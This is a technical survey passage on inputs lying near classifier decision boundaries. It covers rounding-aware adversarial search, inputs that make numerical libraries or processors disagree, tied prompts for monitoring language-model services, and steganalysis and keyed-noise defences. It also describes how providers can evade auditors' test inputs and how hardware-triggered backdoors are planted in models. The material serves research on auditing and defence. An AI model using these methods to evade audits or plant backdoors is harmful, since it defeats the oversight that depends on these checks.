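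A host image close enough to the boundary can have many solutions. If the boundary is 0.1 grey levels away, the weights are normally distributed, and the strip is again about 6 × 10⁻⁵ grey levels wide, then roughly one candidate in 7,000 falls inside the strip, so random sampling would soon find one of the about ten billion solutions. Finding a host image close enough to the boundary is harder.

### The same count as a limit on watermarks

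Petrov and colleagues count these pictures to find how much data a watermark can hold. Each possible message needs its own altered picture, so the maximum number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the count. This limit is 46 bits for an FMNIST image at 70 dB and 182 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. The limits are far higher at lower PSNRs, and Petrov and colleagues calculate roughly 500,000 bits for a 256×256 colour picture at 45 dB.

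Their volume formula fails before 70 dB. It gives zero bits at about 60 dB, and above that it gives a count of less than one image, which is impossible because the host image itself always counts. For perturbations this small, they count the whole-number points exactly, using a 1966 algorithm that exploits symmetry.

Host images with very dark or very bright pixels have fewer candidates, because a value of 0 can only go up and a value of 255 can only go down. In the worst case, this removes one bit per changed pixel value. This is a realistic concern for FMNIST, whose images have black backgrounds. At 70 dB, only five values change in an FMNIST image, so it loses at most five bits, which still leaves about 2.4 × 10¹² candidates.

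Petrov and colleagues also designed a simple scheme that comes close to their limit. It lets every pixel value take any of q neighbouring grey levels, where q = 2⌊255 · 10^(−τ/20)⌋ + 1 and the brackets mean rounding down. At 48 dB there are three levels, so a 256×256 colour picture, which has 196,608 values, can carry 311,616 bits. Just above 48.1 dB only the original level is left, and the scheme carries nothing. A picture can still carry data above that threshold if only a few scattered values change. By the counting formula above, the same picture can carry about 12,400 bits at 70 dB if 1,278 of its values change.

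Even with this many permitted pictures, the useful ones can be hard to find. Petrov and colleagues trained Video Seal, a neural watermarking system, on a single grey picture with high PSNR as the only requirement. It successfully embedded 512 bits but failed at 1,024, recovering only 89.6 per cent of the bits at 40.1 dB. About 600,000 bits should fit at that PSNR.

Files with lossy compression leave much less room for a hidden message than formats such as PNG, which store pixel values exactly. At 42 dB, a conservative lower bound on capacity is about 602,000 bits if the message must survive a mirror reflection, which loses no information, but only about 27,000 bits if it must survive a simplified form of JPEG compression.

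### Rounding without losing the error

*What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) shows in theory and by experiment that ordinary rounding can destroy an adversarial perturbation's effect. The paper proposes a rounding method that keeps the image adversarial. Bonnet, Furon and Bas return to the problem in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*.

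A linear model shows how rounding can take the classifier into account. Instead of sending every value to the nearest whole number, the searcher picks the whole-number change k_i for each pixel value that minimises

k_i² − λ · |w_i| · k_i

Here |w_i| is the weight of that pixel value, and k_i is the number of grey levels it moves in the direction that helps the misclassification. The first term measures distortion and the second rewards progress towards the boundary. When λ is zero, nothing changes. As λ rises, the pixel values with the largest weights change first, each by one level once λ · |w_i| exceeds 1. The searcher raises λ until the label flips. A deep network's gradient changes as the pixel values change, so the searcher needs to recalculate the weights.

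Requiring whole-number pixel values can lower the PSNR without ruling out a solution. For example, if a perturbation with fractional values reaches the boundary at 70 dB and all pixel values matter equally, the whole-number version has to change about 8 per cent of them by one level, which lowers the PSNR to 59 dB. If the weights are normally distributed, changing the most influential 3 per cent is enough, and the PSNR is 63 dB. Both figures are still well above the usual 40–50 dB, so for adversarial examples the requirement mainly rules out the very highest PSNRs.

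### Chimera examples

Boundary inputs need more precise control than this. The 2025 method of Möller and colleagues provides it for inputs that make two software libraries disagree. Let f_i be the model's output with library i, y_i the target label for that library, q the rounding function and ℓ the loss. With m libraries and step size α, each round makes the step

x ← x − (α/m) · Σ_i ∇ℓ(f_i(q(x)), y_i)

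(Möller and colleagues print a plus sign, but the steps have to lower the loss to move towards the target labels.)

The method computes the gradient at the rounded image q(x), the version that will be saved, but applies each step to an unrounded copy. Steps far smaller than half a grey level can therefore add up until a pixel rounds to a different value. Rounding the only copy after every step would erase them.

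The libraries also have different target labels, the image's true class for one and a randomly chosen wrong class for the other. The two gradients push the image in opposite directions and cancel when both labels have a confidence of 0.5, so the image settles near the boundary. Gradients cannot guide it into the strip, so the search checks both libraries' labels for the rounded image after every step and stops as soon as they differ. It takes 2,000 steps to approach the boundary with a single library, then up to 3,000 with both.

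Möller and colleagues tested every pair among six libraries, with 1,024 images per pair on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 and 128 on ImageNet. Five of the libraries (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Intel MKL, Eigen and Apple Accelerate) ran on CPUs, and Nvidia's cuBLAS ran on a GPU.

| Pair | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPU libraries | 16–22% | 9–18% | 27–44% |
| cuBLAS and a CPU library | 17–24% | 95–96% | 100% |

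The large gap between the rows on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet probably comes from convolution. All the CPU versions appear to use the same convolution code, so their results differ only in the later, fully connected layers. The GPU uses different convolution code, and the differences build up through many layers. On FMNIST, where the network has no convolutions, cuBLAS is no easier to tell apart than the other libraries. Apple Accelerate and cuBLAS also ran on different machines from the other four, so their results reflect differences in both hardware and software.

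The ImageNet result improves on the two-phase search of Schlögl and colleagues, which found no boundary inputs there, even with fractional pixel values. The two studies used different networks and compared different things, so the improvement may not come entirely from the search method.

Möller and colleagues compared taking gradients at the rounded image with taking them at the unrounded image and rounding only to check for success. Between CPU libraries, the first method found about 2.2 times as many Chimera examples on CIFAR-10, and between 1.1 and 7 times as many on FMNIST. When one library ran on a graphics processor, the first method found 1 to 2 per cent fewer. It also needs one fewer forward pass per step, because one pass gives both the labels and the gradient.

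The size of the region around each Chimera example where the libraries disagree explains the difference. Möller and colleagues added random changes to Chimera examples without rounding them and checked how often the libraries still disagreed. They measured the changes in units in the last place, the steps between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. Disagreement between CPU libraries rarely extended beyond 100 units. For a bright pixel, 100 units is about 0.0015 of a grey level, the step between neighbouring whole-number values.

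With the graphics processor, the regions on CIFAR-10 reached 100,000 units, or about 1.5 grey levels (the paper's conclusion gives 10,000, or 0.15). At the larger figure, neighbouring whole-number images often produce disagreement too, so the search needs much less precision.

Simpler methods also did better when the regions were large. The boundary search from Schlögl and colleagues' forensic study succeeded in 67.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases with a graphics processor, but in 1.4 per cent with two CPU libraries and never on FMNIST. Bisecting the line between two images of different classes succeeded in 18.1 per cent with a graphics processor and less than 0.1 per cent otherwise.

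Möller and colleagues set no limit on the distance from the host image and report no PSNR, so their success rates can't be compared with those in *iNNformant* at a given distortion. The search could include a PSNR limit by shortening the unrounded perturbation after each step, with a small allowance for rounding. For a final PSNR of 50 dB, for instance, the unrounded image would need a PSNR of about 50.6 dB if the rounding errors are independent. How much this would lower the success rate is unknown.

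### Number formats and similar processors

Zhang and colleagues look for whole-number border images that reveal which hardware and number format a service uses. Their method, hardware and software platform inference (HSPI), maximises

L(F_H(X), y′) + L(F_H′(X), y)

where y and y′ are the labels that platforms H and H′ currently give to image X, and L is the cross-entropy loss. While the two labels agree, raising this sum moves the image away from the shared label and towards the decision boundary. Once the labels differ, it pushes each platform away from the other's label and so strengthens the disagreement.

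The search always found images that a model classified differently in different number formats on the same graphics processor. For example, MobileNet-v3-Small classified one image as a frog in a 16-bit format and as a plane in an 8-bit one. Coarser formats probably make the search easier by widening the strip of inputs on which the formats disagree. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 8 significant binary digits, while the 32-bit format keeps 24, so BF16's rounding steps are about 65,000 times larger.

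Telling processors apart was harder. Zhang and colleagues tried seven number formats and could tell an RTX 8000 from an A100 in all but the two 8-bit floating-point formats. They could not tell the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti in any of the seven. Two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, also gave identical results in a test on one network.

The batch size, the number of images a service processes together, must also match. Some border images worked at a few batch sizes, but none worked at every size. An auditor who doesn't know the batch size would need a separate set of images for each common size.

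The images worked only partly on models other than the one they were made for. Using images made with MobileNet-v2 to identify the number format of other networks gave an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.345, against 0.144 for guessing. Images made with VGG16 gave 0.147, about the same as guessing. Larger training batches improved transfer, but too many search steps made it worse because the images became too specific to the original network.

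Zhang and colleagues keep each image within some range of its host image, but they don't give the size of that range or report PSNR or any perceptual measure. Their results show that whole-number border images exist but don't establish how faint the changes to the host image can be.

### Prompts have no grey levels

A language model reads a prompt as a list of token numbers, and neighbouring numbers don't have related meanings. Token 5,012 might be "harbour" and token 5,013 a closing bracket. The model converts each token to a vector. A searcher with white-box access can shift that vector slightly, but almost no shifted vector corresponds to a real token. The smallest change the searcher can type is a whole token, which a reader can usually see.

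Zhang and colleagues tried a gradient search on text. They represented each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary, moved this list along the gradient, and chose the token with the largest entry. A small step leaves the token unchanged, and a slightly larger one replaces it with a different word, which can change the model's output completely. Rounding pixel values causes the same kind of jump, but changing a pixel by one grey level has far less effect than changing a word.

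With enough restarts, the search found prompts that gave different answers under different number formats. But it was unstable, and it needed a lot of memory because computing a gradient means storing intermediate results from the whole model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method is unsuitable for language models.

They instead asked the models for random words and trained a classifier to recognise each platform from the returned log-probabilities. There were 18 platforms, each a different combination of graphics processor, number format and software. With 256 requests, the classifier identified the right one 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. It recognised every BF16 platform, but only 64 to 74 per cent of requests for each platform using the other 16-bit format. The method needs log-probabilities, so it can't be used on a service that returns only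 text.

### Finding tied prompts by sampling

Chauvin and colleagues avoid gradients altogether in B3IT (black-box border input tracking), their 2026 method for detecting changes to a model behind an online service. They find border inputs, or tied prompts, by sending many short prompts and comparing the first output tokens. The method depends on temperature, a setting T that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. If tokens A and B have logits z_A and z_B, the odds of A over B are

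exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 makes A about 150 times as likely as B, while an exact tie makes them equally likely. As T approaches zero, a prompt without a tie therefore gives the same first token every time, and small changes to the model don't alter it. A tied prompt gives different tokens across samples, but a tiny change to the model can break the tie and leave only one. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, in this limit, sensitivity to almost any small change in the model grows without bound for tied prompts and falls to zero for the others.

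Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to limited numerical precision and to services whose results vary slightly from run to run. In BF16, for instance, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range can easily round to the same value.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many single-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature.
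2. Keep up to five prompts that produced more than one first token.
3. Send each of these 50 times and record how often each token appears.
4. At every later check, send each prompt three more times and compare the results with the record.

If a prompt has two equally likely output tokens, three requests return both of them three quarters of the time. In tests on nine open models, 20,000 prompts per model yielded between 105 and 1,182 with such a tie, or one for every 51 to 571 requests at three requests per prompt. Tests on 131 commercial services, covering 78 models from 34 providers, found at least one tied prompt on 73 per cent of the services with 1,000 prompts each and on 76 per cent with 2,000. Paying for extra reasoning tokens, where a service required them, raised this to 78 per cent. Higher temperatures reveal more tied prompts, but these are less sensitive to changes in the model.

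The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. Suppose a prompt originally returned two tokens equally often. If the model changes and always returns one of them, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model also gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so the method averages the distance over five prompts. All five prompts still produce three identical answers by chance about once in 1,024 checks, or roughly nine times a year with hourly monitoring. In a live test, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

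Setting up B3IT cost about $0.0045 per service, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year. On a benchmark of deliberately altered models, B3IT achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. That cost $2.20 a year at the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while the best competing method that also sees only output tokens cost $67 and scored 0.88. B3IT could often detect a single training step on one example, scoring 0.87.

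B3IT shows that something about a service has changed, but unlike the image methods, it doesn't show which processor the service runs on, because it doesn't look for prompts on which two particular machines disagree. It also has no host input, so there is no distortion to limit.

Someone who needed a tied prompt close to a particular text could try changing a single token. A 20-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow about two million such changes, slightly more than the number of FMNIST candidates at 73 dB. If ties were as common among the resulting prompts as among single-token prompts, between 10,000 and 120,000 would be tied, but nearly all of those would contain a visibly different word.

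## Detecting and concealing such inputs

A tighter distortion limit hides an input better from people, who can only look at the picture, than from programs, which can test the picture's statistics, monitor the model's confidences or search the log of earlier queries. A higher PSNR sometimes makes the input easier for a program to detect.

Raising the PSNR from 50 to 70 dB makes a perturbation almost no harder for a person to notice. Few viewers notice changes of one or two grey levels, and someone who has never seen the original image has nothing to compare the altered one with.

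The faintest boundary inputs of Schlögl and colleagues contain fractional pixel values, so a program that receives the raw values can detect them without any statistics. This doesn't work if the service resizes pictures first, because resizing gives ordinary pictures fractional values too.

### Traces between neighbouring pixels

Steganography hides a message in a picture by slightly changing pixel values, and steganalysis is the search for traces of those changes. Adversarial perturbations leave similar traces, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues described them as a kind of accidental steganography.

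*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) applied one of the earliest and simplest steganalysis tests to handwritten digits. The test predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours by adding half of each of the four nearest values and subtracting a quarter of each of the four diagonal ones. It then averages the differences between actual and predicted values, giving more weight to pixels in smooth areas. The researchers set the threshold for flagging an image at the highest score among 50,000 unaltered training images, and no unaltered test image exceeded it.

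The table shows the share of altered images that the test caught. An attacker with full knowledge of the network generated the perturbations using projected gradient descent.

| L∞ budget | Guaranteed PSNR | Caught, ordinary network | Caught, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.0 dB | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 20.0 dB | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 16.5 dB | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 14.0 dB | 100% | 0.9% |
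| 0.30 | 10.5 dB | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 8.0 dB | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 6.0 dB | 100% | 99.9% |

This detector caught none of the inputs made under a tighter limit of 0.05, which still allows changes of almost 13 grey levels. Changes that large are far from imperceptible.

The formula explains why detection stops so abruptly. If one pixel on a black background becomes brighter, its own difference rises by the full amount and the differences of its eight neighbours fall by the same amount in total, so with equal weights the two effects would cancel. A signal remains only because the bright pixel makes its neighbours' surroundings look less smooth, which lowers the neighbours' weights. On the 0-to-255 scale, a lone pixel that is 2 levels too bright produces a signal only about a hundredth as large as one that is 20 levels too bright. The black background also makes detection easier, because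 pixels there can only become brighter. On a mid-grey photograph, increases and decreases would largely cancel.

The last two columns show that whether a program can detect a perturbation depends on more than distortion. At a budget of 0.20, the test detected every image aimed at the ordinary network and fewer than 1 per cent of those aimed at the adversarially trained one. According to Schöttle and colleagues, first tests suggest that perturbations against the second network change more pixels and do so more uniformly, which keeps each pixel closer to the value predicted from its neighbours. Changing more pixels lowers the PSNR, so the more distorted images were probably harder to detect.

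Adversarial training complements the test because it makes the network resist small perturbations, while the test catches large ones. If caught images count as successes, the adversarially trained network with the test succeeded on at least 96 per cent of images at every budget up to 0.5. The ordinary network with the same test fell to about 50 per cent at its worst.

### Why large pictures give more away

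Later steganalysis tests are much more sensitive. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) recommends two sets of features for finding adversarial examples. The smaller set records the sequence of differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of five pixels that all have the value 100, every difference is 0. Raising the middle pixel to 101 changes the four differences to 0, −1, 1 and 0. A −1 followed directly by a 1 is uncommon in smooth parts of a clean picture, so thousands of such pairs are evidence that the picture has been altered. The features give the probability of each difference from −3 to 3 after every possible pair of preceding differences, once for rows and columns and once for diagonals, for a total of 2 × 7³ = 686 numbers. The larger set has 34,671 features, derived from 45 ways of predicting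 a pixel.

Liu and colleagues also give more weight to pixels that an attack is likely to change. The defender has access to the network, so it can find these pixels by computing gradients towards several randomly chosen classes and seeing where they are large.

A perturbation with a given PSNR can be easier to detect in a larger image, because PSNR averages the error over the picture while statistical evidence adds up across pixels. Suppose a perturbation changes a fraction q of the n pixel values by one grey level, and each change shifts a test statistic by a tenth of its natural standard deviation per pixel value. The total shift grows with qn and its natural standard deviation with √n, so the signal is 0.1q√n standard deviations. If q is 10 per cent, the PSNR is 58.1 dB at either of the image sizes below. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test then detects about 14 per cent of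 altered 32×32 colour images and about 99 per cent of altered 224×224 ones.

The tenth is an arbitrary choice, and real pixels are not independent, but the direction of the effect should hold. At the same PSNR, a larger picture gives a searcher more room and a detector more evidence. Under the same assumptions, the test catches only 8 per cent of the large pictures at 70 dB, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. A tighter limit helps hide perturbations from statistical tests, but only well above the 40–50 dB at which people stop noticing them.

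False alarms also matter more than the detection rates suggest. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) compares detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, if one uploaded picture in 10,000 is adversarial, even a detector that catches every adversarial picture flags about 500 ordinary pictures for each one it catches. Liu and colleagues propose running a separate detector for each known attack. Ten independent detectors, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would together flag about 40 per cent of ordinary pictures.

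### What a reliable detector would imply

Steganalysis finds traces of how someone made an image, but an adversarial example may not have any. Bonnet and colleagues point out that a perfect adversarial example would follow the same distribution as natural images. An extreme case is an ordinary photograph that the network misclassifies, where a test has nothing to find.

Most published detectors have also proved fragile. Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in 2017. According to Liu and colleagues, most worked only on small images or with few classes, and three that relied on a second neural network worked only on handwritten digits or only on CIFAR-10. Detectors that do well against existing attacks have generally failed against attackers who took them into account. Bonnet and colleagues tested current attack and defence tools against each other and concluded that steganography helps the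 attacker more than the defender. Liu and colleagues expected their own detector to hold up better because it is not a neural network.

Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 why reliable detection should be hard. Suppose a detector either rejects an image or accepts it with a label. It works for a host image x at budget ε if it accepts x with the correct label and never accepts an image within ε of x with a wrong one. Anyone with such a detector can build a robust classifier from it. Given an altered image x̃ within ε/2 of x, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̃ for an image the detector accepts and returns its label. The search must succeed because x itself is in range. Every image in range lies within ε of x, so any image the detector accepts has the correct label.

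Robust detection at one budget implies robust classification at half that budget (6 dB lower). A CIFAR-10 detector that was robust on more than 67.6 per cent of images at an L2 norm of 1.0 (34.9 dB) would therefore imply a classifier more robust at a norm of 0.5 than the DDN-trained network of Rony and colleagues, so such claims deserve suspicion.

The argument assumes that the detector withstands every perturbation within the budget, but a detector that stops only careless attackers can still be useful. The classifier it constructs may need a search too long to run in practice, so the proof does not rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists. The proof also requires a true distance, such as the L2 norm. It covers only misclassified inputs, so it does not apply to a boundary input that gets the right label.

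### The near tie

A program can detect boundary inputs from the model's confidences alone. On every processor, the model's confidence for the perturbed shirt image from *iNNformant* was within about 0.0001 percentage points of 50%. A smaller perturbation would not remove this sign, because an image must produce a near tie to be a boundary input.

Adversarial examples show the same sign when the limit is tight, and their confidences look more suspicious as the distortion approaches the smallest possible. If the lead of one logit over the other changes evenly along the path, a perturbation that goes 10 per cent past the boundary gives the wrong class only a tenth of the lead that the right class had at the start. The shirt started at about 96 per cent confidence, so the wrong class would get about 58 per cent. To make the wrong answer as confident as the original right one, the perturbation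 would have to be twice as long as the minimum, which adds 6 dB of distortion.

A near tie is more suspicious the less often ordinary inputs produce one. For an image classifier with 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence gap below 10⁻⁶ is strong evidence of a crafted input if, as estimated earlier, only about one natural image in ten million has a gap that small. A tie is much weaker evidence for language models with coarser number formats. Chauvin and colleagues found that 0.5 to 6 per cent of the short prompts they tested produced a tie, although nobody had adjusted those prompts to produce one.

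### Recomputing the doubtful cases

A service can also recompute doubtful answers without deciding whether anyone crafted the input. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers on five public collections, such as film reviews and news articles, and ran each on the same text in many settings. Changing only the batch shape altered none of 226,104 labels with 32-bit numbers, but it altered some with the coarser BF16 format, mostly where the confidence gap was small. Of the predictions with a gap below 0.01, 30.6 per cent changed, compared with 0.18 per cent of those with a gap of 0.25 or more.

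The paper proves that a label can change only if the gap between the leading class and its rival was at most 2t, where t is the total variation distance between the two lists of confidences. This is because the leading class can lose at most t and its rival can gain at most t. All 375 label changes observed under BF16 met this condition, but so did about 290 predictions that did not change. A service cannot use the condition directly to save work, because it has to run the model twice to know t.

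A practical rule is to recompute only the predictions with the smallest gaps, in one fixed reference setting, and return the recomputed results. Kasa and colleagues report the following trade-offs.

| Test | Share of requests recomputed | Label changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fitted on the same data | 7.1% | 95.2% of 375 |
| Threshold fitted on the same data | 10.8% | 99.2% of 375 |
| Threshold fitted on the same data | 13.8% | 100% of 375 |
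| Threshold fitted on separate data | 22.45% | 44 of 44 |

The results in the first three rows are optimistic because the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the thresholds. The last row is a fairer test, but it covers only one model and 1,274 texts. Catching 44 out of 44 is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 93 per cent.

The rule would be a poor detector of crafted inputs. These collections contain only ordinary text, so every recomputed request would have been a false alarm. The rule is more promising as a way to get consistent answers, and it should also work against crafted boundary inputs. If every machine passes its near ties to the same reference machine, the answer no longer depends on which machine received the request.

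Looking for a small gap between the top two logits misses some unstable answers. Some classifiers pad short texts with empty tokens on the left, which changes the position number of every real word. In classifiers based on the language model GPT-2 that learn a separate code for each position, changing the amount of padding altered 20.1 per cent of the labels. Where the leading logit was ahead by 4 or more, changing the padding altered 363 of about 121,000 labels, while the precision and device comparisons showed no changes in 3.65 million cases.

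### Noise with a secret key

In their 2025 study of linear algebra libraries, Möller and colleagues propose a defence that works without detecting crafted inputs. The model's owner adds a little noise to each image before classifying it. A random-number generator computes the noise from the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same noise and results stay reproducible. Someone without the key can't predict where the noise will move an image. If they place an image inside the thin strip between two libraries' boundaries, the noise will very likely move it out, so that the libraries agree again.

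The noise has to be larger than the regions where the libraries disagree. The researchers set it to 1,000 units in the last place for FMNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10, or about 0.015 and 1.5 grey levels for a bright pixel, and saw no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They tested it against a search for Chimera examples that allowed for this kind of noise but used the wrong key. The search's success rate fell from 19.2 per cent to zero on FMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 95.3 per cent to zero when one library ran on a graphics processor, and from 18.0 to 0.69 per cent when both ran on ordinary processors.

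Adversarial training was not enough. It moves the decision boundary, but the libraries still disagree in a thin strip along the new one.

Keyed noise works equally well against an auditor's boundary inputs. A provider who adds it to every picture doesn't need to recognise test images, and can give an innocent reason for the noise. An auditor who relies on such inputs would therefore want the contract to forbid the provider from altering them.

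### What a query log shows

A label-only search sends many versions of the same picture to the service. Stateful detectors, such as Blacklight, store a compact fingerprint of each query and flag new queries that match old ones too closely. A tighter limit makes the search easier to detect, because the search needs more queries and these become more alike as it approaches the host image.

Once a search on a 224×224 colour image keeps its queries at a PSNR of at least 40 dB to the host image, every query lies within an L2 distance of 3.88 of the host. Any two of these queries are then at most 7.76 apart, which gives a PSNR of at least 34 dB between them. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by tens of grey levels per pixel, for a PSNR of around 10 dB.

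Similar pictures also arrive for ordinary reasons. A fixed security camera sends almost the same frame all day, and phone users upload several shots of one scene. The detector must therefore account for the kind of pictures a customer normally sends, and a threshold that suits a photo service could be useless for a security camera company.

A query log does not record a search that took place elsewhere. Someone with white-box access can finish an adversarial example on their own machine and send it once, and an auditor can do the same with a boundary input computed in advance. But repeated measurements, such as the identical queries that an unstable boundary input requires or the fixed prompts of the language-model monitor B3IT, are not hard to find in a log.

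### Auditors who need to stay unnoticed

Auditors have to conceal their test inputs too, because a provider who recognises a test can send it to the approved machine or model.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, design tests assuming that the provider may spot and evade them. Their method (IBSF) checks whether a provider has altered or compressed a customer's model. It perturbs an ordinary picture, within a fixed norm, until K classes have nearly equal confidences. The auditor later sends the picture to the service and compares the returned label with the original model's. Tampering shifts the decision boundaries much more than rounding does, so these pictures don't have to lie extremely close to a boundary.

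More tied classes make the test more sensitive. When someone altered a CIFAR-10 model in a way designed to change as little as possible, a picture with two tied classes revealed the tampering 35.7 per cent of the time, and one with ten revealed it 65.2 per cent. If tampering simply reshuffled K tied classes at random, the label would change with probability 1 − 1/K, or 50 per cent for two classes and 90 per cent for ten. Both measured rates are a little over 70 per cent of these values. A test using five independent pictures with ten tied classes each would miss the tampering about once in 200 tries.

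Bai and colleagues also prove that sensitivity rises with K, but the proof has little bearing on tampering. Under their assumptions, sensitivity reduces to the entropy of the original model's confidences, which is the same whether or not anyone has changed the model, so the experiments are better evidence.

The pictures look almost identical to their originals. PublicCheck, an earlier method that uses an image generator, left more visible marks, such as a distorted eye on a wolf. But a provider can check the model's confidences instead. A picture for which the model gives each of ten classes about 10 per cent confidence stands out far more than a two-way tie, so the most sensitive tests are also the easiest for the provider to recognise.

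Bai and colleagues tested what happens when a provider obtains 1,000 test pictures and tampers with the model while preserving its answers on all of them. Detection with the leaked pictures fell to zero, but with 1,000 fresh pictures it dropped by only about 10 per cent, because pictures made from different originals lie near different parts of the boundary. Making fresh pictures is practical for the auditor, since each takes about four seconds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The test covered only a provider who already had the test pictures, so it does not show how well such pictures would escape a provider who screens every incoming request for near ties.

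Tests that identify processors are even more exposed, since Schlögl and colleagues do not claim to hide them from anyone who can run the model on several processors. A provider with that ability would not have to run every picture twice. If only one natural image in 10,000 has a confidence gap below 0.001, rerunning just the pictures below that gap on a second processor would take almost no extra compute, and a disagreement would almost certainly reveal a test, even one with a PSNR of 70 dB.

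Auditors also risk accusing an honest provider, because a different batch size, number format or amount of padding can change a label even on the agreed hardware. Before drawing conclusions, an auditor would have to measure how often the test inputs' labels change under each of these settings.

### When nobody altered the image

All the distortion measures compare an input with its host image, and using them assumes that the model is sound. In their 2026 work on hardware-triggered backdoors, Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker who can manipulate a model before it is deployed can make it label a chosen, unaltered image differently on different processors. The manipulated models kept almost all of their accuracy on other images. Because the chosen image is unaltered, the perturbation is zero, the PSNR is infinite, and a test of image statistics cannot detect it.

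The image still lies close to the manipulated model's decision boundary, so a check for near ties between class scores could detect it. Most of these backdoors survived small amounts of input noise but not larger amounts. Running the model with different batch sizes was an unreliable defence, and switching to a coarser number format helped only partly. Changing the model was the most effective defence, since a single step of further training on clean data removed most of the backdoors.
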